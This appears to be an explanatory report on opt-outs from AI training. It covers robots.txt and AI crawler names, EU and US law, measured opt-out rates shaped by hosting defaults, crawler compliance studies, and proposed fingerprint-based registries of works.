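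Site owners who refuse crawlers by name have to know each name and what the crawler is for. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 24 names linked to AI, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) used 63. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot for its search engine, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when someone's question calls for it. Owners can also list Google-Extended, which isn't a crawler, to keep their pages out of some of Google's AI models while Google's ordinary search crawler continues to fetch them.

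Some crawlers collect pages for several purposes, so an owner who blocks one to prevent training may also disappear from search results. These crawlers make more than a third of classified crawler requests, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites. A shared signal against training would help, and Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect one in robots.txt. The signal won't cover pages that a chatbot fetches to answer a question.

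The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, is a separate format for refusing text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. An owner can put the refusal in a dedicated file, in the headers sent with a page or in a tag inside the page, but hardly anyone does. Liu and colleagues found a simpler "noai" tag, proposed by the art site DeviantArt, on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues studied about four million domains in *From robots.txt to ai.txt* and found that robots.txt was still the main way to state such wishes.

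### What European and American law say

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rightsholder has not opted out. To opt out, the rightsholder must expressly reserve that use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material on the public web. A rightsholder who does nothing therefore permits the mining. Once the use is reserved, the developer needs authorisation, according to a text published by the European Parliament (2026). The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these rights reservations.

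Courts are still working out whether training an AI model counts as mining. In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, the Hungarian publisher Like Company objects to Google's Gemini chatbot using its articles. In his advice to the court, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar called the questions about training hypothetical and warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional. According to Cornelißen, he nevertheless concluded that the mining exception usually covers training if developers avoid pirated sources and respect opt-outs. He accepted robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to opt out. The court often follows such opinions, but it has not yet ruled.

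The form of a valid opt-out is also unsettled. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) compares the legal wording in five countries. German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, Polish law also asks for metadata, and Slovak law does not specify a form. In a German case over LAION, a non-profit that built a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, one Hamburg court thought a sentence in ordinary language might be machine-readable, and the appeal court called the question disputed. The Federal Court of Justice will rule on the case on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file inadequate because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

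The European Commission wants to draw up a list of accepted opt-out formats that developers must obey. It consulted on the list between 1 December 2025 and 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, but had not published it by October.

American copyright law has no equivalent exception and no formal opt-out. Courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use, weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the work. In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with AI developers on training with books, though one ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. A refusal in robots.txt doesn't settle whether copying is fair use.

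Some American website owners therefore rely on contract law. Reddit claims Anthropic broke its terms of service by scraping the site. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* notes that courts are sceptical of terms a visitor never explicitly accepted. Reddit's case may be stronger than most, because Anthropic is a sophisticated company that allegedly knew the terms, and because Reddit offered an authorised way to get the data.

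European law lets rightsholders opt out of AI training, but only a website's operator can edit its files. A photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site can't edit the newspaper's robots.txt.

### From popular sites to the ordinary web

Opt-outs spread quickly after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the best-known early measurement, Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind three collections of training data. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in those collections covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for text from the best-maintained sites. Restrictive rules appeared on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of sites.

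Later studies have confirmed that the answer depends heavily on which sites researchers examine.

| Sites | Date | Share asking at least one AI crawler to stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable news sites (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | nearly 60% |
| Most popular sites worldwide (Liu and colleagues) | October 2024 | 12% to 14% |
| Other popular sites (Liu and colleagues) | October 2024 | 8% to 10% |
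| Listed sites in five European countries (Lawenda) | October 2026 | 1.3% |

Small differences in definition don't explain a gap this wide. News sites have valuable text and staff who know how to protect it. The share of reputable news sites refusing an AI crawler was 23% in September 2023 and later rose, while Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found such rules on only 9.1% of misinformation sites. Publishers may also be refusing in order to negotiate. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that dropped their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

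Companies that want publicity seldom opt out of AI training. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the crawler-access files of 569 young technology companies in October 2026. Eighteen companies (3.2%) blocked a training crawler, three blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 named no AI crawler. The researchers run a business that measures companies' visibility in AI answers, but they fixed their method in advance, and it was simple enough to leave little room for bias.

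### Who wrote the opt-out

Lawenda's study is the largest attempt to find out who sets these signals. It covers Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, which share the EU rule but have different hosting markets. In October 2026 Lawenda visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded in each country, reaching 3,445,751 sites.

A site counted as opting out if its owner or host had blocked a named generative AI crawler from the whole site, used a signal such as ai-train=no or TDMRep, or written a refusal in ordinary language in certain files. Rules that blocked every crawler did not count, because they show no particular objection to AI. Lawenda then compared each robots.txt file with the templates that hosting companies use, and looked for identical files on different sites.

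The opt-out rate ranged from 0.70% of sites in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Well over 90% of the opt-outs in every country relied on robots.txt, and fewer than 2% relied mainly on TDMRep. Among sites that excluded crawlers by name, between 20% in Poland and 42% in Slovakia named only one company's crawlers, leaving other companies free to collect the same pages.

Defaults made an enormous difference to how many of a company's customers opted out.

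| Company | Starting position | Share of its sites opting out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, online shops (Poland) | Opt-out on | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, online shops (Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary) | Opt-out on | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Opt-out off | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, website builder | Opt-out off | 0.19% |

The gap is far wider than in Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, where participants at least saw the question. Many shop owners may never have opened the page with this setting.

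Shoptet's figures come from a single change in the summer of 2026. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 of its shops and found that 23 gained the Content Signal between mid-August and mid-September. Merchants can separately allow, refuse or leave unset the use of their pages for search, AI answers and AI training. Shoptet preselects yes for search and no for training, and leaves AI answers unset, as Lawenda confirmed by opening a trial shop in November. About 1% of Shoptet shops allow all three uses. The rest have no Content Signal line in their files, perhaps because the owner cleared the setting or the new default never reached the shop.

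This template accounts for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, assuming none of these shops would have opted out in another way. So one company probably more than quadrupled the Czech rate within weeks. Adjusting for hosting platform removed 90% of the Czech Republic's difference from Germany and 84% of Slovakia's, so national attitudes can explain little of either difference.

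Nobody knows whether the merchants agree with the setting. A shop owner may want AI systems to know about its products, and the low refusal rate among technology companies suggests that many businesses wouldn't refuse unprompted. As with Do Not Track, the better default depends on how many people object, so one that suits sites full of illustrations may be wrong for most shops. The legal status of such a default is also unsettled. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court let the photographer rely on a reservation made by an image agency, but the agency held a licence from him, a closer relationship than a merchant has with a web host.

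### The sites missing from the lists

Lawenda's lists miss many sites that opt out of AI training. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely appears in its records. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, the only one of the five that publishes its full list of domains, and reached 7,787 of them. Of these, 4.30% opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%), compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, which missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs. Blocks on CCBot caused the difference, since opt-outs that didn't name it were about as common on the list as outside it.

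The correction also changes who appears to be sending the signal. Company defaults account for 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample, where files written for a single site make up 47%. Defaults are therefore much less dominant across the Slovak web as a whole than on the list, though they still decide what happens on the platforms that use them. Nobody has a comparable sample for the other four countries, where the lists cover between 13% and 31% of registered domains.

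Not all the apparently individual files reflect an owner's decision, either, because 43% of those checked looked machine-generated. But the study may also undercount opt-outs. Lawenda's program may have missed up to a quarter of them, by the most cautious estimate. It also couldn't detect when a company such as Cloudflare blocks crawlers before they reach a site, because this leaves no trace in the files. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want this blocking.

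Lawenda compared the platforms at one point in time, did not randomly assign customers to them, and identified each platform from the same file that contains the opt-out. A merchant who replaced the whole file would not be counted under that platform, which probably makes merchants look somewhat more likely to keep the default than they are. But neither problem could plausibly account for the difference between 2% and 60%.

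### Artists who want to refuse and can't

Artists' wishes are much clearer than shop owners'. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, two-thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. More than 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, and 79% expected AI-generated art to have at least a moderate effect on their job security. These artists may be more opposed to AI than most artists, because the researchers recruited through artists' networks and 59% of the sample already used Glaze, a tool that alters images to make them harder for AI models to imitate.

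Yet 119 of the 203 had never heard of robots.txt. After a short explanation, nearly all of them understood it and 75% said they would probably use it, though 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Of 38 artists who already knew about robots.txt and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

The researchers also looked at 1,182 artists' websites, most of which ran on one of eight hosting services. Only one of these services, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists on it had excluded an AI crawler. Squarespace offered a switch for excluding AI crawlers, which 17% of the artists there had used. Carbonmade excluded GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers, who could not change the setting. Across the eight services, well under a tenth of the artists' sites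 had an opt-out.

This is the nearest thing to a registration rate for AI training, since the survey indicates how many artists have the wish and the websites show how many have recorded it. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but the gap between 97% and less than 10% is too large for that to matter much. The Squarespace figures also show how much difference motivation makes. Artists used the switch about 90 times as often as Squarespace customers in Lawenda's five countries, although the two studies took place at different times and in different markets. Yet more than four in five of the artists on Squarespace left it off.

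### Refusing training on chats and posts

AI companies also train on what people type into their products, and here the company that wants the data chooses the default. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Google's Gemini app had a similar setting, on by default for adults. Anthropic had generally not trained on personal chats until August 2025, when it asked Claude users to choose on a form with permission already switched on. It said that if users agreed, it would keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. All three companies excluded business customers' data by default.

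Social networks also train AI on users' data unless they object. Meta began training on the public posts of adults in the EU in May 2025 and let them object through an online form. LinkedIn extended its training to European members' data that November, with the setting on by default.

None of these companies appears to publish how many people refuse. Squarespace's 0.19% would be a poor estimate for them, because people may care more about private conversations than about a shop's product pages, and Anthropic's users saw the question. But the Squarespace artists' behavior suggests that most people leave such a setting alone even when they have a strong reason to change it.

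These user settings can also undermine a website's opt-out. Suppose an illustrator blocks GPTBot but allows ChatGPT-User, so that people can still ask ChatGPT about her work. When someone does, the text of her page may become part of the conversation. Liu and colleagues point out that the text could then end up in training data if a setting in that person's account lets OpenAI train on the conversation.

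## Whether AI crawlers and developers follow the signal

A refusal in robots.txt works only if a crawler reads the file and obeys it. Most of the crawlers that large AI companies use to collect training data seem to do both. Programs that fetch a page to answer one person's question comply much less reliably. Even when a crawler complies, the refusal does not remove copies that developers already have.

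### Crawlers that collect training data

Liu and colleagues ran their own websites and recorded whether visiting crawlers followed robots.txt. Seven did: OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and the crawlers of Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but didn't follow it.

A larger study by Taein Kim and colleagues, *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), used 40 days of logs from 36 university websites, which were visited by 130 bots that identified themselves. On one site, the researchers posted three increasingly strict robots.txt files in turn, and compliance fell as the rules tightened. The table gives compliance scores for the strictest file, a full ban, where 1 means complete compliance.

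| Crawler | Operator | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | obeyed | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | obeyed | 1.00 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity, an AI search company | no result | 0.20 |
| Applebot | Apple | obeyed | 0.04 |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | read the file but ignored it | 0.03 |

Only one site carried the ban, so the scores of crawlers that rarely visited are based on few visits and are less exact than they look. A crawler that obeys the ban on 80% of its visits would still have about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score if it visited only five times.

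Crawlers also identify themselves, and nothing stops an operator from using another company's name. Kim and colleagues found that impostors sometimes accounted for apparent violations by bots that normally follow the rules. That could explain why Applebot did so badly in one study and well in the other, although Apple may also have treated the sites differently. The opposite error, missing a company's crawler, is harder to spot because a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser never appears in a study of bots that give their names.

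### Fetching a page for one person

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products checked robots.txt and did not fetch pages it disallowed, though ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, once visited without reading the file. OpenAI has since removed the language about compliance from its documentation, according to PPC Land. OpenAI now says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts the visit. Perplexity says the same about its own page fetcher, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file.

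Test results from autumn 2026 matched these policies. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI services questions about pages on two websites they controlled. They put a different tag in each page's address so they could match a request to a service even if the request did not identify it. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while ChatGPT-User never requested it.

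The researchers also saw no such request that they could trace to xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. Its fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser, sent a median of six requests per question and used IP addresses on more than a thousand networks. A site owner can't block it by name and would struggle to block it by address. The test sites allowed every crawler, so none of these services broke a ban, but a program that never opens the file is unlikely to follow its rules.

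TollBit, which sells licensing for web content, found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached addresses the sites had disallowed, according to Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT's fetcher did this on the most sites, but it also had the most opportunities to, because more sites had disallowed it than any other fetcher. PPC Land points out that a newer fetcher may have a low count only because few sites have heard of it. TollBit benefits if publishers conclude that robots.txt isn't enough, but its finding is consistent with what OpenAI says about its own bot.

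OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before it opens a page, and a person who asks ChatGPT to read an article could have opened it themselves. The comparison with a browser is weaker once a company keeps the page for other people. In every trial of the companies' developer services, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used a page fetched for one customer to answer another's question. One visit can therefore supply many answers, which is more like a search engine than a browser.

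### Adding a ban after the crawlers have been

Adding a refusal to an existing site may do little to change what chatbots say about it. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies. They served each visiting crawler different details, such as that Alice came from New York or that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later mentioned Los Angeles, the researchers knew which crawler had supplied the page. After two months they questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 repeated details from the sites.

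The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and put a full robots.txt ban on the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. Only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped for both groups.

The crawlers had collected the pages before the ban existed, so this isn't evidence that the chatbots disobeyed it. It shows that a ban doesn't remove copies already collected, at least not within two weeks. The study covered 20 small sites and didn't include a ban from the first day, which might have worked much better.

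Ten of the 18 chatbots returned details that only a search engine's crawler had seen, often one run by another company. Claude's answers came from pages collected by Brave, for example, and some of those from Alibaba's Qwen came from pages collected by Google. A site owner who refuses every AI crawler by name would not prevent this, and refusing search crawlers as well could remove the site from search results.

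Websites can also use a header called Cache-Control to state how long others may reuse a copy of a page. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings and asked about the same page again up to 80 minutes later. OpenAI kept its copy for about half an hour whatever the header said, and xAI never fetched the page again during the test. Anthropic ignored the header until mid-October 2026, then began to fetch pages marked "no-store" afresh each time. On other people's sites, however, only 42% of its answers about such pages respected the instruction. The change shows that a company can start to honour a signal quickly, without new technology or a new law.

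### What an obedient crawler leaves open

Even if GPTBot obeys a newspaper's refusal, OpenAI may still have articles it collected earlier, since developers had been collecting web pages for years before anyone could refuse GPTBot by name. The EU's copyright directive lets developers keep copies for as long as text and data mining requires, and doesn't specify what should happen to those copies if the owner opts out later.

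A developer can also get a site's pages from a third party such as Common Crawl, because many site owners who refuse AI crawlers don't refuse Common Crawl's. Among sites that named crawlers in their refusals, the share that also refused Common Crawl ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland across the five countries Lawenda studied. The other sites let Common Crawl archive pages that any developer can then download, including the developers they have refused.

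*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on AI and contract law, calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it only addresses direct scraping. A developer can keep its own crawler away from a site and still buy the site's text from a company that scrapes for others. Liu and colleagues found that, of 23 crawlers run by third parties for AI assistants, one read and respected robots.txt and 20 never fetched it, which gives little reason to expect such companies to follow it. A site's robots.txt also doesn't cover copies of its text on other websites, which set their own rules.

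An opt-out is hardest to apply to models that have already trained on a page. A developer can fairly easily drop the page from its next dataset, but it can't delete the page from a finished model, because training spreads each page's influence across the model's internal numbers. Removing that influence reliably would usually require retraining the model without the page, which is very expensive. An opt-out therefore comes too late for a model already in use, and mainly helps keep newer work out of future models.

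### Why outsiders can rarely tell

Unlike a household that gets an unwanted sales call, a website's owner gets no sign when a developer trains on a page despite an opt-out. The website's log may record a visit from GPTBot, but not what OpenAI did with the page afterwards. A visit from Common Crawl's crawler is even less informative, because the log doesn't record who later downloads the archive.

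A model's answers are also weak evidence of whether its developer followed the signal. A chatbot that describes a photographer's work may be drawing on its training data, a live search or a review on another site. Models sometimes recite text from websites that restrict AI crawlers, but the developer may have collected that text before the restriction or from an archive.

Seiden and colleagues' method gives much firmer evidence because they planted details in pages in advance. They drew each detail from at least 1,000 possible values, so a chatbot had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing one by accident, and about one in a million of producing two. They suggest that the same method could trace training data over a longer period. Ordinary news articles contain no such details, and an illustrator can't add them to pictures that a developer collected years ago. A model trained on a page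 with planted details may also never reproduce them.

The AI Act gives outsiders some help by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers must name the main public datasets, describe their crawlers and list the web domains that supplied the most content. Larger companies must list the top 10% of domains by volume, and smaller ones may list fewer. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

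A large newspaper that has refused a developer's crawler for years may find its name on such a list and have good reason to ask how the developer got its articles. The list won't show which articles the developer used, or whether it collected them before the refusal. Most illustrators won't find their own small sites on the list. If their pictures appear on an image agency's site, they can't tell from a summary that names the agency whether their own work was used.

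### What European rules ask of developers

Developers who breach the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the opt-out a legal force that robots.txt lacks by itself, since ignoring the file isn't clearly illegal, according to *Putting GenAI on Notice*. But the Commission, like everyone else, has difficulty finding out what went into a model, unless it demands the developer's records.

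The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet the act's requirements. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise that their training crawlers will follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. The promise doesn't cover fetching a page to answer a user's question, so a company can keep it even if ChatGPT-User or a similar program ignores robots.txt. Lawenda adds that following the Code doesn't prove compliance with copyright law, and that rightsholders may still opt out in other appropriate ways.

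By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no promise about robots.txt. Both companies still have to obey the Act and would have to show that they do in some other way.

Neither the act nor the Code settles which signals count besides robots.txt. The Commission plans a list of accepted formats to settle this. Its consultation evaluated seven formats and revealed strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We ?*, a summary by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies. The Commission held a workshop on the formats on 2 June 2026 and published a report on it within days (CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol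 Workshop* (2026)).

Until the Commission publishes its list, rightsholders have to guess which opt-out methods it will include. IPTC, the standards body for news publishers, recommended thirteen techniques in March 2026, according to its *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Using all of them is a lot of work for a publisher, and a developer that wants to respect every refusal has to check for each one. A short official list would help both, but it could leave out people who had refused in good faith by some other method.

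### What counts as a refusal

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued the non-profit LAION for copying one of his pictures from an image agency's website. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary language, prohibited automated copying. In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg decided for LAION under a separate exception for scientific research, which rightsholders can't opt out of. The court's remark that an ordinary sentence might be machine-readable therefore didn't affect the result. Lawenda quotes the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais, who thinks the remark contradicts the introductory text of the copyright directive.

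The appeal court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025. It held that the requirement was open to any technology and mentioned robots.txt and the TDM Reservation Protocol among the forms under discussion. The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026 and is due to rule in December. The Budapest Court of Appeal treated robots.txt as a valid machine-readable objection in a 2024 case about a search engine.

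The Hungarian case against Google, *Like Company*, could matter more, because the EU's Court of Justice may decide whether opt-outs apply to training at all. The Hungarian court asked whether training a language model involves copying in the legal sense, and whether the mining exception covers it. If training involves copying that the exception doesn't cover, developers would generally need permission even from rightsholders who never opted out. If training involves no copying, an opt-out would still restrict the collection of pages but might not restrict training on a copy the developer already held lawfully. If training involves copying and the exception covers it, as the EU court's adviser has suggested, opt-outs would keep their present role.

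Rightsholders want developers to honour any refusal that is clear to a human reader. In July 2025 a coalition of European authors', performers' and publishers' organisations called the Code and the training-data template a missed opportunity to protect their rights. Their strongest argument is that developers chose to collect the work, so developers should have to find out whether they are allowed to.

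Developers want a few predictable signals. Google signed the Code but warned that requirements departing from EU copyright law could slow the development of AI in Europe. A crawler that visits billions of pages can easily check one standard file, while interpreting each site's terms of use takes more work and produces mistakes. That argument was stronger in 2021, when LAION copied Kneschke's picture, than it is now that AI models can easily read terms of use. The Regional Court of Hamburg similarly suggested that companies able to build such models could also use them to recognise a refusal.

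Counting refusals written in ordinary language as opt-outs would add relatively few sites. Lawenda estimated that the share of sites refusing AI training or data mining in their terms of service ranges from 0.005% in Slovakia to 0.092% in Poland. In Germany, where about two-thirds of sites link to a page of terms, counting sites that refuse only in their terms would increase the number of opt-outs by about 5%. But the number of sites understates the number of works affected, because one image agency's terms can cover pictures by thousands of photographers.

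## Registries that list works instead of websites

A robots.txt file covers one website, but copies of a picture or article often end up on sites its author doesn't control. If a newspaper publishes a photograph, a blogger copies it and a fan posts it on social media, crawlers can still collect it from those three sites even if the photographer adds a refusal to her own.

The way developers build image datasets makes this worse. LAION's dataset is a list of links, and a developer downloads each picture from wherever its link leads. The list has no column for where a picture first came from, according to *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, an article by Spawning, a start-up that makes opt-out tools. A developer who wanted to respect the photographer's refusal couldn't tell that the blogger's copy was her picture.

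The photographer could instead put the refusal in the file's metadata, but websites often remove metadata when people upload pictures. Spawning tested one format, the C2PA manifest, and found that X and Pinterest removed it. Several groups have therefore tried to build a central list of works that developers can check wherever they find a copy.

### Spawning's list of addresses

The best-known early attempt is Spawning's Do Not Train registry. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* recommends that creators use it in three steps:

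1. Register any website they own, by sending an email from an official address at that site. The entry then covers everything on the site, including later additions.
2. Search Have I Been Trained, a Spawning site that displays the pictures in LAION's dataset, and mark their own.
3. Use a browser extension to add copies they come across elsewhere.

Developers can check the registry with a software package from Spawning. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed to leave listed pictures out of its next model's training data, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face also backed the registry. By March 2023, Spawning had reported about 80 million opted-out images, roughly 1.4% of LAION's dataset.

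The registry's main weakness is that it lists web addresses. Balan, Black and colleagues (2023) point out in *DECORAIT*, which describes a prototype registry from the University of Surrey and Adobe, that such a list may miss some copies of a creator's work. If the photographer's picture is at 50 addresses and she finds 30 of them, the other 20 stay available, and so does any copy that somebody posts later. Spawning acknowledges in its guide that creators using the extension have to know where to find their work.

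The registry also depends on developers choosing to use it, as the online catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* notes. The entry, written after September 2025, describes the public site as under maintenance.

In May 2024, OpenAI promised its own tool, Media Manager, which would let creators identify their works and tell OpenAI whether it could train on them. OpenAI aimed to have it ready by 2025 but missed that date. Even if finished, it would have covered only OpenAI, so creators would have needed to repeat the process with every other developer.

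### What the European Commission's study proposed

The European Commission commissioned a feasibility study of a central opt-out registry in April 2025 and published the results in July 2026. The researchers interviewed and surveyed interested groups, reviewed existing documents and held a workshop. They found that current opt-out methods are fragmented and often ineffective, and that developers receive contradictory signals, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. Developers wanted automated checks that could run on huge datasets without much delay or expense.

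The researchers concluded that an EU registry could help if it identified works by their content instead of their web address. It would hold a content fingerprint for each work, a short code that anyone with a copy can recompute. The researchers recommend the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open-source system that became an international standard in 2024.

Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post in favour of the idea, describes how a rightsholder would register a work:

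1. Compute its ISCC.
2. Create a record in the registry.
3. State the opt-out in that record.

A developer would check a file in three steps too:

1. Obtain the file.
2. Compute its ISCC.
3. Look the code up in the registry.

The photographer can compute the code in her own browser without uploading the picture, and the registry wouldn't store the picture. If she changes her mind, she only has to update the record, whereas she couldn't edit a notice inside copies that other people hold.

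Developers can check a file only after downloading it, so websites still have to handle the traffic. The study therefore also describes a list of websites that have opted out, which developers would check before visiting a site. This list would work much like robots.txt.

### How to compute a fingerprint

An ISCC combines several codes, each computed from a different aspect of the file. For a picture, the content-code is the most useful one for finding copies. The software computes it roughly like this:

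1. Turn the picture grey and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. Describe the small picture as a mixture of patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to narrow stripes. The mathematical method is called a discrete cosine transform, and it gives each pattern a number for how strongly it is present.
3. Keep the 64 numbers for the broadest patterns and find their median.
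4. Write 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.

The result is a string of 64 ones and zeros. Comparing two pictures means counting the positions where their strings differ. Identical pictures differ in none, and unrelated pictures differ in about 32, as two sets of 64 coin tosses would.

California's DROP system uses ordinary hashes, which match only identical details, so they would not work for pictures. Saving a photograph again usually changes the file, even if nobody can see the difference.

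### One photograph, reposted and cropped

Suppose the photographer registers a picture of a harbour with a red boat in one corner. A blogger saves a smaller, compressed copy under a new name. Someone else crops the picture to just the boat and posts it.

| Part of the ISCC | Computed from | Blogger's copy | Crop of the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-code | Title and description | Lost if the blogger drops them | Probably lost |
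| Semantic-code | What the picture is about | Very similar | Perhaps similar |
| Content-code | Broad light and dark areas | Nearly identical | Very different |
| Data-code | The file's raw data | Different | Different |
| Instance-code | The exact file | Different | Different |

The blogger's copy should match. When shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, it looks almost the same as the original, so perhaps one or two of the 64 positions change. Trimming a narrow strip from the edge would also change only a few.

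The crop of the boat would probably escape detection, because when it is shrunk to the same size, its broad areas of light and dark have little in common with those of the original harbour picture. The semantic-code might still show that both pictures contain a boat, but so do thousands of other people's photographs. Wolters Kluwer's post says that fingerprints of this kind can recognise a work after cropping, which is true when little is cut away but too optimistic when much is.

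Neural networks can match pictures better than short strings can, but they take more computing. Balan and colleagues trained one to recognise pictures after cropping, resizing and recompression. A second network then compared the most likely matches using 55 overlapping areas of each picture, so it could detect a match between parts of two pictures.

### What a small error rate means for a billion files

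A registry also has to avoid matching unrelated pictures. If it allows more differences between two codes, it finds more altered copies but produces more false matches.

Suppose a developer checks a billion files against 10 million registered pictures, which makes 10¹⁶ comparisons. If every string of 64 ones and zeros is equally likely and the registry accepts up to *d* differences, the expected number of false matches is

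*10¹⁶ × [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, d)] / 2⁶⁴*

Here C(64, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* positions differ, and 2⁶⁴ is the number of possible strings.

| Differences allowed | Chance that two unrelated pictures match | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 18 billion billion | almost none |
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | about 370 |
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | about 2.8 million |

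An error rate of one in 3.6 billion would wrongly exclude about 0.28% of the developer's files. The real figure would probably be higher because many photographs share a similar layout, such as a bright sky above darker ground or a face in the middle. Longer codes would reduce the problem, as would a second check like the one in *DECORAIT*, whose designers added it because they found it hard to set a reliable similarity threshold for large collections.

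For an opt-out from AI training, false matches do fairly little harm. The developer loses some pictures it could have used but can easily replace most of them. A missed match means training on a work against its owner's wishes, which is very hard to undo. The registry should therefore tolerate a fair number of false matches. That would change if each match triggered a payment or a human check. At ten seconds each, 2.8 million matches would take about 7,800 hours to review.

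### A pilot and a working example

The EU study recommends piloting a copyright registry before any wider launch. Developers would use one central search tool linked to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). For example, a record label could register through a music body and a photographer through a national office.

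This design fits what rightsholders want. In May 2026, the EU's intellectual property office found that the information in existing copyright databases was often incomplete, but the groups it consulted didn't want a central copy of everything, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study*.

A similar registry already exists for works that anyone may use. CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot, lets museums, libraries and rightsholders declare works that are out of copyright or under an open licence, and identifies them by ISCC. It gathered almost 6.5 million declarations in 18 months, against a target of five million. Open Future, a think tank that helped to run the project, calls building the registry "the easier part" in *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026) and asks who should operate one permanently.

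CommonsDB is good evidence that a fingerprint registry can handle millions of works, but weak evidence that one would work for opt-outs. A museum with a catalogue can declare many works at once, while many people who object to AI training work alone. A developer also has much more reason to look up works it may freely use than works it may not.

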